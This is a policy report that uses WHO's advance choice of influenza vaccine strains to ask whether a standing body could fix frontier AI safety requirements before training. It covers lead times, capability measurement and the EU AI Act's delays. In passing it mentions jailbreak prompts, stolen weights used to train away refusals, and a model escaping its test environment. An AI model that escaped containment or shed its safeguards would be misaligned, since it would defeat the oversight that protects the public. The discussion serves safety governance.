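# What the WHO's advance choice of influenza vaccine strains suggests for the timing of frontier AI safety requirements

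## How influenza vaccine strains are chosen, and the question this raises for AI

Twice a year the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, recommends which influenza viruses the next season's vaccines should contain. An expert group chooses them in February for the northern hemisphere and in September for the southern, months before anyone can know which viruses will cause that season's illness. The group has to choose early because vaccines take months to manufacture. The viruses keep changing in the meantime, so each recommendation is partly a forecast, and occasionally the forecast is wrong.

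People who write rules for artificial intelligence have a problem that looks similar at first. Companies train new general-purpose AI models in quick succession, each generation can do things the last could not, and some safety measures take a long time to put in place. A permanent body modeled on the WHO's could meet on fixed dates and decide, before the next models go into training, which safety measures their developers must have ready. Whether the influenza example supports this idea depends on the details of how strains are selected.

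### Antigenic drift

According to WHO's *70 years of GISRS* (2022), seasonal influenza affects up to a billion people a year, of whom three to five million fall severely ill and as many as 650,000 die of respiratory disease. Vaccination is the main defence, but a vaccine that worked well a few years ago may be much less effective today.

The reason is mostly one protein, haemagglutinin (HA), which every influenza virus carries on its surface and uses to attach to the cells it infects. Most protective antibodies against influenza bind HA and can block this attachment. *Improving influenza vaccine virus selection* (Ampofo, Baylor and colleagues, 2011), which reports on a WHO review of the whole selection process, notes that the level of these antibodies in the blood correlates with the level of protection. This correlation holds when the virus's HA matches the one that the antibodies formed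 against.

That match weakens over time because influenza viruses copy their genes with many errors, some of which alter HA where antibodies bind. A virus with such an alteration can infect people who were immune to its parent, so it leaves more descendants. Eventually, older antibodies recognise most circulating viruses poorly. Virologists call this process antigenic drift. (Two viruses differ "antigenically" when antibodies against one work poorly against the other.) In a conference talk, *Near-real time mapping of the human neutralizing antibody landscape to influenza*, Jesse Bloom (2026), a virologist at the Fred Hutch Cancer Center, reported that the HA of one common subtype, H3N2, has accumulated more than 45 mutations in 18 years, or about five every two years. The mutations that last tend to be in the regions that neutralising antibodies target.

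An older case shows how a vaccine falls behind the circulating virus. The H3N2 virus in the vaccines of 2008 and 2009 was A/Brisbane/10/2007. According to the reconstruction in *Joint visualization of seasonal influenza serology and phylogeny to inform vaccine composition*, only one major clade (a group of viruses with a recent common ancestor) was circulating by September 2009, and it had descended from the clade that the Brisbane virus represented.

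Current seasonal vaccines cover three groups of influenza virus: A(H3N2), A(H1N1)pdm09 (which descends from the 2009 pandemic virus) and B/Victoria. Many vaccines used to cover a fourth, B/Yamagata, but laboratories have confirmed no circulating cases of it since March 2020. Each group drifts at its own pace, so the experts choose a strain for each separately, and in many years they leave one or more of the strains unchanged.

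### The network behind the recommendation

Influenza vaccines date from 1942 (US National Academies, *Countering the Pandemic Threat Through Global Coordination on Vaccines*, 2022), and scientists soon saw that they would have to be updated as the virus changed. WHO began an influenza programme in 1947, before its constitution came into force. Hay and McCauley (2018), in *The WHO global influenza surveillance and response system (GISRS)*, date the laboratory network to 1952. They describe its purpose, which is the same today, as monitoring how the viruses change and relating those changes to the disease they cause. The network began with a World Influenza Centre at Mill Hill in London and 21 collaborating laboratories, most of them in Europe and North America. It has been called the Global Influenza Surveillance and Response System (GISRS) since 2011.

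Formal advice on what to put in vaccines came about two decades after the network's founding. Ampofo and colleagues date the first formal recommendations to 1971, while according to WHO's *Global Influenza Programme* page, the network has selected vaccine viruses since 1973. WHO has made a separate recommendation for each hemisphere since 1998. The arrangement took more than forty years to reach its current form, so copying it quickly may be difficult.

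GISRS includes more than 160 National Influenza Centres in 136 countries, according to *In Memoriam*, a 2026 obituary of the influenza virologist Nancy Cox. Seven WHO Collaborating Centres, in Australia, China, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, do the detailed laboratory work. WHO's *Science, surveillance and solidarity* (2026) announced that Senegal, South Africa and Hong Kong would add three more. Four Essential Regulatory Laboratories supply the reference materials that manufacturers use to check the strength of their vaccine. Hay and McCauley call the system "largely informal" and based on trust.

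### From a swab to a recommendation

Throughout the year, National Influenza Centres test swabs from patients with a fever and a cough, identify the type of virus and report the results to FluNet, WHO's public database. Each centre also grows some of the viruses and sends a selection to a Collaborating Centre. The selection should represent the country's cases by date, place and age group. It should also include unusual viruses, such as those from especially severe cases, those that resist antiviral drugs or those that the standard kits cannot identify.

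Each step leaves out most of the samples from the one before. Between 2014 and 2019 the network tested an average of 3.4 million specimens a year. National laboratories now share around 20,000 virus samples a year with the Collaborating Centres, which characterise more than 5,000 isolates. These figures come from different WHO pages and different years, so ratios between them would be unreliable, but the orders of magnitude are right.

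To characterise a virus, a Collaborating Centre tests how well antibodies from ferrets infected with known viruses work against it. The centre also sequences the genes of at least some of the viruses to see which clade they belong to. The centres and the regulatory laboratories also test blood serum from people who had the latest vaccine. If their antibodies work poorly against a circulating virus, the vaccine probably needs a new component.

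The laboratories hold teleconferences six weeks and two weeks before the formal meeting to share their newest data. WHO sends a summary of each call to the national centres and to vaccine manufacturers. Manufacturers also receive potential candidate vaccine viruses, which are viruses that a laboratory has prepared so that factories can make vaccine from them. By the time the experts meet, manufacturers have a fair idea of what the decision might be. This early notice is deliberate, because a company that starts preparing for two or three likely outcomes loses less time than one that waits for the announcement.

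Then the experts meet. For the September 2026 meeting WHO (2026) invited the Collaborating Centres, the regulatory laboratories, some national centres, a modelling centre and the international network that tracks influenza in animals. The agenda went through the laboratory findings, the state of influenza around the world and the serum studies before it came to the recommendation itself. (The same meeting also considers animal viruses that might one day start a pandemic.)

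Ampofo and colleagues list four criteria for changing a component of the vaccine:

- a variant has emerged that differs from earlier viruses both antigenically and genetically;
- the variant has spread geographically and has a link to outbreaks of disease, which suggests that it will matter in the coming season;
- antibodies from the existing vaccine neutralise the variant less well;
- a suitable candidate vaccine virus exists.

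The second criterion requires a modest forecast. The experts judge which existing variants are becoming more common and do not try to guess which mutation will appear next. Modelling groups now supply estimates of which variants will grow, but a variant that nobody has collected cannot enter the vaccine.

The fourth concerns production rather than the hazard, and it rules out prescribing a protection that nobody can make in time. More than 95% of influenza vaccine comes from viruses grown in hens' eggs, according to *Predictive evolutionary modelling for influenza virus by site-based dynamics of mutations*, and some viruses, especially recent H3N2 ones, grow badly there. If no laboratory has a version that grows well, the experts may know exactly which virus they want and still be unable to recommend it.

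WHO announces its recommendation immediately after the meeting. National or regional authorities then approve the vaccine composition for their own countries. The recommendation does not bind them, but they nearly always follow it.

### The recommendation of September 2026

On 25 September 2026 WHO published its choice of strains for the southern hemisphere's 2027 season. CIDRAP's *WHO selects viruses for 2027 southern hemisphere flu shots* reported that the experts had reviewed influenza activity from February through August, and that the southern season usually runs from April through September. The recommendation lists three viruses, with one version of the list for vaccines grown in eggs and another for vaccines made by newer methods (in cell cultures, or from recombinant protein or nucleic acid). The table shows it alongside the previous two recommendations.

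| Component | Southern 2026 (chosen September 2025) | Northern 2026–27 (chosen February 2026) | Southern 2027 (chosen September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1, all vaccines | A/Missouri/11/2025 | A/Missouri/11/2025 | A/Missouri/11/2025 |
| H3N2, egg-based | A/Singapore/GP20238/2024 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 | A/Darwin/1454/2025 |
| H3N2, other methods | A/Sydney/1359/2024 | A/Darwin/1415/2025 | A/Darwin/1415/2025 |
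| B/Victoria, egg-based | B/Austria/1359417/2021 | B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025 | B/Tokyo/EIS13-175/2025 |
| B/Victoria, other methods | B/Austria/1359417/2021 | B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 | B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 |

The names give the virus type, the place where someone collected it, a laboratory number and the year. WHO always asks for a virus "like" the named one, so the recommendation fixes what the vaccine should protect against, and manufacturers, who have to grow the virus, can use any candidate with the same antigenic properties.

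WHO's September 2026 recommendation listed the same strains as its February 2026 recommendation. Two of the three components were new compared with WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2025), which covered the previous southern season. WHO's *Recommended composition of influenza virus vaccines* (2026), the February technical report, gives the reasons for both changes and shows how the four criteria were applied.

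H3N2 was a nearly textbook case, meeting all four criteria. A new group of viruses, subclade K, had appeared in every region of the world and predominated in many countries. Ferret antibodies against the H3N2 viruses in the 2025–26 northern hemisphere vaccine recognised subclade K poorly, and serum from vaccinated people was often less effective against it too. Laboratories had suitable viruses from Darwin for both methods of production.

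The change to the B component was a bolder decision. Influenza B was scarce worldwide that winter, but two related subclades, C.3 and C.3.1, had been making up a growing share of it in eastern Asia and North America, though only "in recent weeks". Antibodies from the existing vaccine worked poorly against them. The experts decided that the trend was real and replaced the existing vaccine virus, which had been collected in 2021. Every egg-grown sample of the new subclades had picked up changes that remove a possible attachment point for a sugar molecule on HA, and antibodies against these samples recognised the wild viruses less well than antibodies against the cell-grown version did. WHO still recommended an egg-grown virus from Tokyo, presumably because the experts preferred an imperfect match for the new subclades to a perfect match for older viruses.

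For H1N1, the experts found that ferret antibodies against the Missouri virus still recognised recent viruses well. They kept that virus, which had been added to the vaccine only five months earlier.

### How developers build frontier AI, and what rules could ask of them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers build one in stages, which matter here because the proposal is to fix requirements "before training".

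In pretraining, a very large neural network learns to predict text and other data. This sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, and can occupy enormous data centres for months. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions, use software tools and work through long problems. Developers test the model after training and at many points along the way, and they often do not know what it can do until they have tried it. Their own staff start using it during or after this testing, for instance to write code and run experiments. Internal use can last for weeks or months, and outsiders may not know that the model exists. Release comes last, often in stages. In 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong hacking abilities so that they could fix their defences before wider deployment. SecureBio's *Preparing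 for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* approves of this but calls it an ad hoc success that depended on one company's decision. Some developers publish the weights, and cannot recall them once others have copied them.

The sequence of training, evaluation and deployment is becoming less clear. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) pointed out that governments were writing laws on the assumption that capability gains come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods, such as having a model use more computation to reason when it answers. A model that keeps learning while people use it also has no clear end to its training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates this with a hypothetical coding assistant. Normally, its developer freezes the weights, evaluates the frozen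 model and deploys exactly that model. If the weights keep changing, users soon have a model that nobody evaluated. "Before training" could therefore mean before pretraining, before a later round of training, or before a nightly update. A body that fixed its requirements at the start of pretraining would be setting them for a model that may change a good deal before release, and again after it.

A safety requirement here means a measure that a developer must have in place before it trains, uses or releases a model. Most proposals draw on a fairly stable set of these measures.

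Capability evaluations test what a model can do in fields where misuse or loss of control would be dangerous, such as biology or hacking. They matter in themselves and because other requirements depend on them. Many companies have policies that set capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which stricter measures begin to apply. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, credits the core of the idea to METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and some advisers in early 2023. The developer has to ask which abilities it would be unprepared to handle safely today if its models showed them.

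Misuse safeguards are meant to stop people from getting dangerous help from a model. Developers train the model to refuse, filter requests and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. People can disagree about which safeguards a given level of risk requires. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, cites the allegation that GPT-5.3-Codex reached OpenAI's own "high" risk level for cybersecurity and that the company then released it without certain safeguards that some critics said this level required.

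Securing model weights means protecting them from theft. A thief who has the weights can run the model without any of the developer's filters, and can usually train away its refusals too. Containment during tests keeps the model being evaluated from reaching outside systems, using isolated machines, restricted network access and some way to stop the run.

Incident reporting rules require developers to tell an authority when something has gone wrong. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) called for such rules, along with whistleblower protection, a register of frontier systems, and access for outside auditors from the start of a model's development. These measures have been adopted unevenly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticised Britain because the government institute that evaluates frontier models before release relied on companies to grant access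 voluntarily, and because the country had no effective system for reporting AI incidents.

### The argument by analogy

Several writers have applied ideas from public health to AI. The closest to strain selection is probably *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which divides the emergence of a type of AI incident into six phases and has a panel of specialists judge, from incomplete incident data, which phase it has reached. WHO's experts make a similar judgement about a spreading variant. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes finding patterns of faulty output across many uses of AI and applying them to single answers, roughly as a doctor applies population statistics to a patient. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on the monitoring of medicines after approval, aviation safety reports and the surveillance of financial transactions. All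 three papers discuss how to monitor AI systems that are already in use. None has a panel choose protections for systems that do not yet exist, and no published work seems to have used influenza strain selection as a model for doing so. The argument below is therefore this report's own.

In Microsoft's *Global Governance*, a collection of essays on institutional models for AI, the editors came to the sensible view that people should worry less about which institution AI governance most resembles and more about which functions it needs. In those terms, GISRS's functions are to pool measurements, make judgements on a schedule, commit producers to a choice in advance and revise that choice half a year later.

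In an AI version, public institutes and companies might run capability evaluations on existing models throughout the year and pool the results with incident reports. A few expert laboratories would examine the surprising results. Some weeks before each meeting, developers would get a summary of what the evidence suggested so far. Twice a year, the body would name the measures developers must have in place for models that enter training in the next period. It might, for example, require stronger containment because of recent gains in hacking ability but leave the biology requirements unchanged.

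Such a body would be entitled to exist, on the strength of the influenza example, if six things were true:

1. Protection takes longer to prepare than the hazard takes to change. Put more exactly, the lead time (from the decision on a protective measure to its being in working order) exceeds the warning time (from the first reliable sign of a hazard to its wide arrival).
2. Experts can measure the hazard in a way that they agree on.
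3. They can forecast it well enough, over the lead time, to choose the right protection more often than a simple rule would, such as keeping last year's choice.
4. Committing early gives better results than waiting for more evidence.
5. Errors are tolerable, and the body corrects them at a later meeting.
6. Producers and regulators follow what the body decides.

Conclusion: a similar standing body could set safety requirements for frontier AI before training.

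The argument depends on six premises being true of AI, and influenza is an example of a case where they are true, or true enough. AI does not have to resemble a virus in any general way, so someone who finds the comparison far-fetched still has to say which premise fails.

Premise 1 matters more than its place in the list suggests. WHO would much rather choose later than February, and Ampofo and colleagues attribute the early date to production constraints. The influenza system is therefore evidence that a body can choose in advance tolerably well when it has no alternative, but not that choosing in advance is wise for anyone who could wait. Premise 4 has to be argued for AI on its own merits.

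None of the listed premises captures the fact that an AI developer makes both the hazard and the protection, whereas vaccine manufacturers do not make the influenza virus. The developer also usually knows more about each than any outside expert. This makes premise 6 harder to satisfy, since developers have an interest in how the hazard is described. But because the developer makes the hazard, an AI authority with legal powers can tell it to hold the model back when the protection is late. WHO has never had this option because it cannot delay the flu season.

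The premises can hold for some requirements and not for others. Securing a data centre against a determined government may take years of construction and hiring, while a developer can adjust a filter on a model's answers in an afternoon. It could therefore make good sense to choose data centre security requirements in advance, but very little sense to do so for filters.

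## Lead time in vaccine production and in AI safety measures

WHO's experts choose strains in February because the first doses have to reach American clinics in August. Rockman and Laurie (2025), in *Understanding the Implications of Delaying Seasonal Influenza Vaccine Recommendations*, describe the steps in between. Both work for the vaccine manufacturer CSL Seqirus, which would face many of the difficulties if WHO chose later, so their conclusions call for some caution. Their dates are still a good starting point for testing the first premise, that protection takes longer to prepare than the hazard takes to arrive.

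### From candidate virus to injection

Work on the vaccine begins before the WHO recommends strains. Because many influenza viruses grow poorly in eggs, laboratories cross each promising virus with a high-yielding laboratory strain and look for offspring that have the new surface proteins and still grow well. They do this all year "at risk", meaning that the effort is wasted if the experts choose a different virus. According to *Selecting Viruses for the Seasonal Influenza Vaccine*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, some manufacturers also take a risk by starting to grow a virus in January, based on their best guess of what will be recommended.

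How soon production starts after the announcement depends on which strain the experts chose. If they kept last year's strain, manufacturers already have the virus. If they chose a new strain for which candidates exist, each manufacturer tries several, picks the one with the highest yield and grows a seed stock from it, which takes three to four weeks. If nobody has a usable candidate, the crossing and checking must happen first, and Rockman and Laurie allow about eight weeks for the whole job in a compressed schedule.

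Manufacturers then grow the virus in fertilised hens' eggs, which they have ordered well in advance. Meanwhile, the Essential Regulatory Laboratories prepare two testing reagents, a reference sample of the antigen and sheep antibodies against it. The reagents arrive about nine weeks after WHO lists the candidate virus. According to *Current and Emerging Cell Culture Manufacturing Technologies for Influenza Vaccines*, the only validated potency test depends on them. Without them, a manufacturer cannot measure how much HA its product contains, so it could have plenty of antigen in storage and still be unable to make doses of known strength.

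Once the reagents arrive, the manufacturer blends the strains, fills syringes and tests for sterility. Licensing mostly happens in parallel with production. *An overview of the regulation of influenza vaccines in the United States* says that an advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually meets in late February or early March. European regulators used to require a clinical trial of the updated vaccine as well, and *Assaying the Potency of Influenza Vaccines* pointed out that dropping it could shorten the timetable significantly. Part of the lead time therefore came from a rule that regulators could change. The first doses arrive 22 to 26 weeks after the recommendation, in August in the United States and September in Britain.

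Many of these steps overlap, so the total time is shorter than the sum of their durations. But the vaccine needs all its components, so one late strain delays the whole vaccine. In 2017 a candidate for the new H3N2 strain existed but yielded too little for CSL Seqirus, and WHO added a replacement to its list seven weeks after the recommendation. In 2019 the experts postponed their H3N2 decision by four weeks to see more data. In each case, manufacturing of one of the four strains started five to seven weeks late.

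From such cases, Rockman and Laurie calculate that a four-week postponement would cut the northern production window from 25 weeks to between 15 and 17. Most of this eight-to-ten-week loss comes from missing preparation, because their scenario assumes a late-breaking strain for which no laboratory has a candidate ready. If laboratories had prepared candidates for each plausible outcome, a four-week postponement should shorten the window by closer to four weeks.

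The lead times given in the literature conflict less than they appear to, because they have different end points. It takes about six months from the recommendation to the first available vaccine, and about nine to the winter peak of illness. *Assessing the Potential Reduction in Morbidity and Mortality* (Kissler, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) gives up to eight months, counting to the start of the season. Forecasting studies often use twelve, which makes sense because a vaccine chosen in February is still supposed to work the following February. The relevant figure for the first premise is six months, plus the weeks it takes to vaccinate people. The longer figures matter for forecasting, since errors grow the further ahead a forecast looks.

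### When a choice has to come first

The lead time is how long a protection takes to prepare, and the warning time is how long before a hazard becomes widespread its first reliable sign appears. If the lead time is shorter than the warning time, people can wait for the sign and still be ready. They need to choose in advance only if the lead time is longer, in which case they have to start work before the sign appears, by at least the difference between the two times.

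A modelling study that Rockman and Laurie discuss covered nine northern hemisphere influenza seasons and found one in which a later strain decision would have improved the vaccine's match. In that season, the clade that went on to dominate made up less than 10% of viruses at the time of the February decision, passed 10% only in July and reached 25% in August. If July counts as the first reliable sign, the warning came about five months before a peak in late November or December. The first doses took about six months to produce, so waiting for that sign would have meant missing much of the season.

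Lead time is a bigger problem in a pandemic, because a new virus can spread at any time of year. According to an account from the National Academies Press, the first pandemic vaccines in 2009 reached the United States and Hong Kong at the peak of the main wave, largely too late to help.

So the first premise is true of influenza with current methods, but that could change because manufacturers can shorten the lead time, L.

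### A faster vaccine and an unchanged calendar

On 5 August 2026 the FDA approved Moderna's mFlusiva, the first influenza vaccine in the United States to use messenger RNA (mRNA). An mRNA vaccine contains genetic instructions for HA, which the recipient's cells follow to make the protein, so the manufacturer does not have to grow virus. The agency had refused in February to review the application but reversed itself about a week later. CIDRAP's *First mRNA flu shot gets FDA approval* reports that the approval is full for people aged 50 to 64 but "accelerated" for older adults, meaning conditional on further evidence.

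Estimates of the time mRNA would save tend to vary with the estimator's employer. In *mRNA-1010 and the Future of Seasonal Influenza Prevention* (2026), Panagiotopoulos, Tsakri and colleagues, who work at a university and not for a manufacturer, say they think mRNA could cut production from six to eight months to two or three. They add that manufacturers would still face quality control, sterility testing, regulatory review and limited factory capacity. Kissler and colleagues, a team of seven with six members at Moderna, suggested that WHO could choose strains up to three months later. Rockman and Laurie expect mRNA to take about as long as existing methods, because manufacturers would still need potency reagents and have to fill syringes.

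In 2023 the FDA chose the strain for COVID-19 vaccines in mid-June and the rollout began in mid-September, according to *Is the Flu Shot Market a Slam Dunk for mRNA Vaccines?* Rockman and Laurie report that the 2022 and 2023 updates became available 11 to 17 weeks after WHO's advice. That is at least five weeks faster than the 22 to 26 weeks for egg-based influenza vaccine, so their numbers are hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Updating an influenza vaccine might take somewhat longer, because it has three strains where the COVID-19 vaccines had one or two. A saving of one to three months seems likely.

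WHO has not changed when it selects strains. In February 2026 it named the strains for nucleic acid vaccines, which include mRNA vaccines, on the same day as those for egg-based ones. It did so again in September, seven weeks after the approval, which was too soon to expect reform. But recombinant vaccines have been on the American market since 2013, and they did not move the date either. *Influenza Vaccines*, a review of the available types, says that one of them takes only six to eight weeks to produce.

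There are decent reasons for setting one date for all vaccines. Most vaccine is still made in eggs, so a later date for everyone would leave most of the world short of it. A later date for mRNA alone would require a second decision each season and put two sets of strains in use. Myles Minter, an analyst at the investment bank William Blair, told BioPharma Dive that a uniform recommendation "basically takes away" mRNA's advantage (*FDA nod is just the first hurdle for Moderna’s potential blockbuster flu vax*, 2026). Moderna's president, Stephen Hoge, who has an obvious interest in a later date, has said that European leaders favour one, according to BioSpace's *Moderna’s mRNA Tech Could Boost Flu Shot Efficacy*.

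In the *Slam Dunk* article, Raffael Nachbagauer, who led Moderna's influenza programme, raised the less drastic possibility of a rolling selection, in which the experts would choose some strains early and others later. An AI body could similarly give each safety requirement its own date, based on how long it takes to prepare.

### How long AI safety measures take

Nobody has published a production schedule for AI safety measures comparable to the one for vaccines. The evidence consists of scattered cases, which suggest lead times ranging from days to years.

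Running an existing evaluation is quick. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI had given staff and outside testers only days with its newest models, down from months. The testers complained that this was too little time to do the work properly, so days are a lower bound and several weeks are probably more realistic. Designing an evaluation for an ability that nobody has measured takes longer.

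Lead times for misuse safeguards vary more. Adjusting a filter is quick, but a new kind of safeguard takes months, judging by Anthropic's filters against "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden help. The company described a prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* at the end of January 2025 and had a version in service in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Those four months don't include the research that led to the prototype.

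Securing model weights against a capable government is the slowest of the technical measures. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, 2024) describes five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-resourced state attackers. It concludes that protection against them would need considerably more investment over the coming years. Some of the work involves hardware and buildings, which are hard to change once a data centre is running.

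Technical standards are also slow, in their case because many parties have to agree on the text. The International Organization for Standardization says that developing one usually takes about three years. How long a law takes varies widely. California's SB 53, which mainly requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, took about a year from its introduction in January 2025 to its entry into force. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act came into force in August 2024, with its duties for "high-risk" systems due to start two years after that.

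Those duties are the clearest case so far of a legislature setting AI requirements in advance and then finding that the means of meeting them were not ready. They cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing credit, as well as AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The Act left the technical detail to European standards, and a company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

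In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. It said that standards and guidance were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Companies had also lobbied for a pause, and the cost of compliance was part of the argument, so the late standards were probably not the only reason. According to the *National Law Review*'s *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have begun. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, more than six and a half years after the original proposal, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, more than seven years after it.

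Without standards for the AI Act, as without reagents for a vaccine, there is no agreed way to check that a product meets its requirements, even if the product exists. WHO's experts avoid this problem by considering whether a suitable candidate virus exists before they recommend a strain, whereas the EU's legislators set a date first and hoped the standards would be ready by then.

The EU moved faster on frontier models by not waiting for a formal standard. Independent experts started drafting a code of practice for general-purpose AI in autumn 2024, and the Commission published the final version about nine months later, in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show compliance until standards exist. As with mRNA vaccines, a different production method shortened the lead time, but a voluntary code binds developers less firmly than a standard backed by law.

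Nine months is still long compared with the time between model releases. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). At that rate, a company would release about fifteen models in the six months it takes to make an influenza vaccine. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because several of those releases may be variants of one design with similar risks. The number of models matters less than how soon one of them has a dangerous ability that earlier models lacked.

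### The lag before a capability spreads

For AI, the closest thing to a warning time is the delay between a new capability appearing in a closed model and appearing in a downloadable one. The capability usually appears first in a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's own service, so the developer can filter requests and suspend accounts. Some months later a downloadable model has it too, and anyone can then run that model with the safeguards removed.

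Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, called this interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly after someone first reaches it, so she doubts that governments could stop the capability from spreading without very intrusive controls. She recommends that they use the interval to prepare society for it.

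The buffer is currently short. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model was about three months behind the best public closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found a longer lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). Benchmark lags are only a rough guide to the lag on any particular dangerous skill. The developer may also have been using the closed model internally for some time before its release, so prompt disclosure would lengthen the warning with little burden.

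Six months is enough to find and repair many software flaws, if someone evaluates the closed model for hacking ability and tells the people who maintain the software. Three months might be enough to update an existing screening system, such as the checks that some companies make on orders for synthetic DNA. Neither is long enough to write a standard or pass most laws. The warning time also falls to almost nothing if someone steals the closed model's weights or a leading developer publishes its own. Weight security therefore protects the time available for all the other measures, and it has the longest lead time of the technical measures.

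The lag gives no warning to the developer that first builds a model with some dangerous ability, because no earlier model has shown that ability. The first reliable sign may be an evaluation result on a model that already exists, on servers that a thief might already have entered. The developer can still delay release until safeguards against public misuse are ready, but delay helps less against theft or a model's escape from its test environment, which can happen before release. Testing partly trained versions of the model, or smaller models of the same design, may give the developer earlier hints.

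The table collects these estimates. Its last column assumes that the developer is willing to delay a release or that an authority can force it to.

| Measure | Approximate lead time | What it has to be ready for | Must someone choose it before seeing the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running an existing evaluation | Days to weeks | Release of the developer's own model | No |
| Building a new misuse safeguard | Four months or more | Release of the developer's own model | No, though the delay may be costly |
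| Securing weights against state attackers | Years | Theft, from training onwards | Yes |
| Writing a technical standard | About three years | Later models from many developers | Yes |
| Passing a law | One year to more than five | Later models from many developers | Usually |

The first premise therefore holds for weight security, standards and most legislation. It holds for evaluations and most misuse safeguards only if a release cannot be delayed. Containment during tests is an intermediate case. A developer can probably set it up in weeks or months, but must decide to do so before training because it has to work from the first test.

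A twice-yearly meeting suits these lead times less well than it suits those of influenza vaccines. A vaccine takes about half a year to make, and each hemisphere needs a new one every year, so WHO can review the evidence and recommend strains in time for manufacturers to supply the next season. Few AI safety measures take about half a year. A requirement for a filter may come months too late if it has to wait for the next meeting. If a body revised its specification for data centre security every six months, it could leave the builders without a settled design.

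## What can be measured: antigenic distance and AI capability

Anyone who chooses a protection in advance needs to know how much the hazard has changed since the last choice. WHO's experts have a standard unit for measuring this, but AI evaluators have many different scores and disagree about which ones matter. The comparison with influenza is therefore weakest on the second premise, that experts can measure the hazard in a way they agree on.

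### The haemagglutination inhibition assay

The standard test is the haemagglutination inhibition (HI) assay, which uses red blood cells as a stand-in for the cells that influenza infects. HA sticks to red cells, so a virus mixed with them binds them into a loose mesh. If antibodies have covered the HA first, the cells stay separate and sink to form a small red dot at the bottom of the well. A technician can tell the two results apart by eye.

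The antibodies come from ferrets that have never had influenza, because a first infection produces antibodies that are fairly specific to one virus. *H128N Substitution in the Sa Antigenic Site of HA1 Causes Antigenic Drift* describes a typical procedure. The laboratory infects a ferret, draws blood 21 days later and treats the serum with an enzyme to remove substances that would interfere with the test. It then dilutes the serum to 1:20, 1:40, 1:80 and so on. It adds the same dose of virus to each dilution and, half an hour later, the same amount of chicken red blood cells. The titre is the highest dilution at which the serum still completely prevents the cells from clumping. A serum that does this at 1:160 but not at 1:320 has a titre of 160.

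Suppose that an antiserum has a titre of 1280 against the virus that infected the ferret and 160 against a new virus. The titre has dropped eightfold, and virologists express the drop as a number of halvings:

antigenic distance = log2(1280 / 160) = log2(8) = 3 units

Laboratories usually treat a fourfold difference, or two units, as significant. A difference of one unit may be noise, since repeating the same test can easily give a result one dilution higher or lower.

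The H3N2 change of February 2026 involved drops of about this size. In WHO's results, antiserum against A/Croatia/10136RV/2023, which represented the existing vaccine, had a titre of 320 against its own virus and 40 against the subclade K virus A/Darwin/1415/2025, also an eightfold drop. Against five of six other recent subclade K viruses, the titre was below 40, the lowest value the table reports. Those viruses were probably more than three units away, but the test could not measure how much more.

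Single results can be misleading. In the same report, antiserum against B/Pennsylvania/14/2025 had a titre of 80 against its own virus and 320 against B/Virginia/20/2025. The formula gives a distance of minus two units, but a distance cannot be negative.

### Antigenic maps

Smith and colleagues (2004), in *Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus*, averaged out such errors. They collected HI results for 79 antisera and 273 H3N2 viruses from 1968 to 2003. About a fifth of the possible pairings had been measured (4,215 of 21,567). They represented each virus and each antiserum as a point on a flat map, and a computer moved the points until the distances between them fitted the measured titres as closely as possible. The position of a virus tested against ten antisera depends on ten distances, so one bad reading hardly moves it.

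To check the map, the team used it to predict 481 of the missing results and then measured them in the laboratory. The predictions were off by an average of 0.83 units, which is less than one dilution step. Bedford, Suchard and colleagues did a similar check on H3N2 and three other groups of influenza virus in *Integrating influenza antigenic dynamics with molecular evolution* (2014). Maps with two dimensions predicted the held-back results better than maps with one, three, four or five. This simplicity was not guaranteed, and it makes the experts' work much easier.

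On the 2004 map, H3N2 viruses form clusters about 4.5 units apart, and the virus drifts an average of 1.2 units a year. WHO's experts generally updated the vaccine when they expected the next season's viruses to be at least two units from the vaccine strain. Other influenza viruses drift more slowly. Bedford and colleagues estimated 0.42 units a year for B/Victoria.

Mutations differ too much in their effects for counting them to replace ferret tests, though counting would be cheaper. Smith and colleagues found that changing one amino acid in HA moved the virus by 0.37 units on average. One change, at position 145, moved it by about four units, enough on its own to require a new vaccine strain.

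### From antibodies to protection

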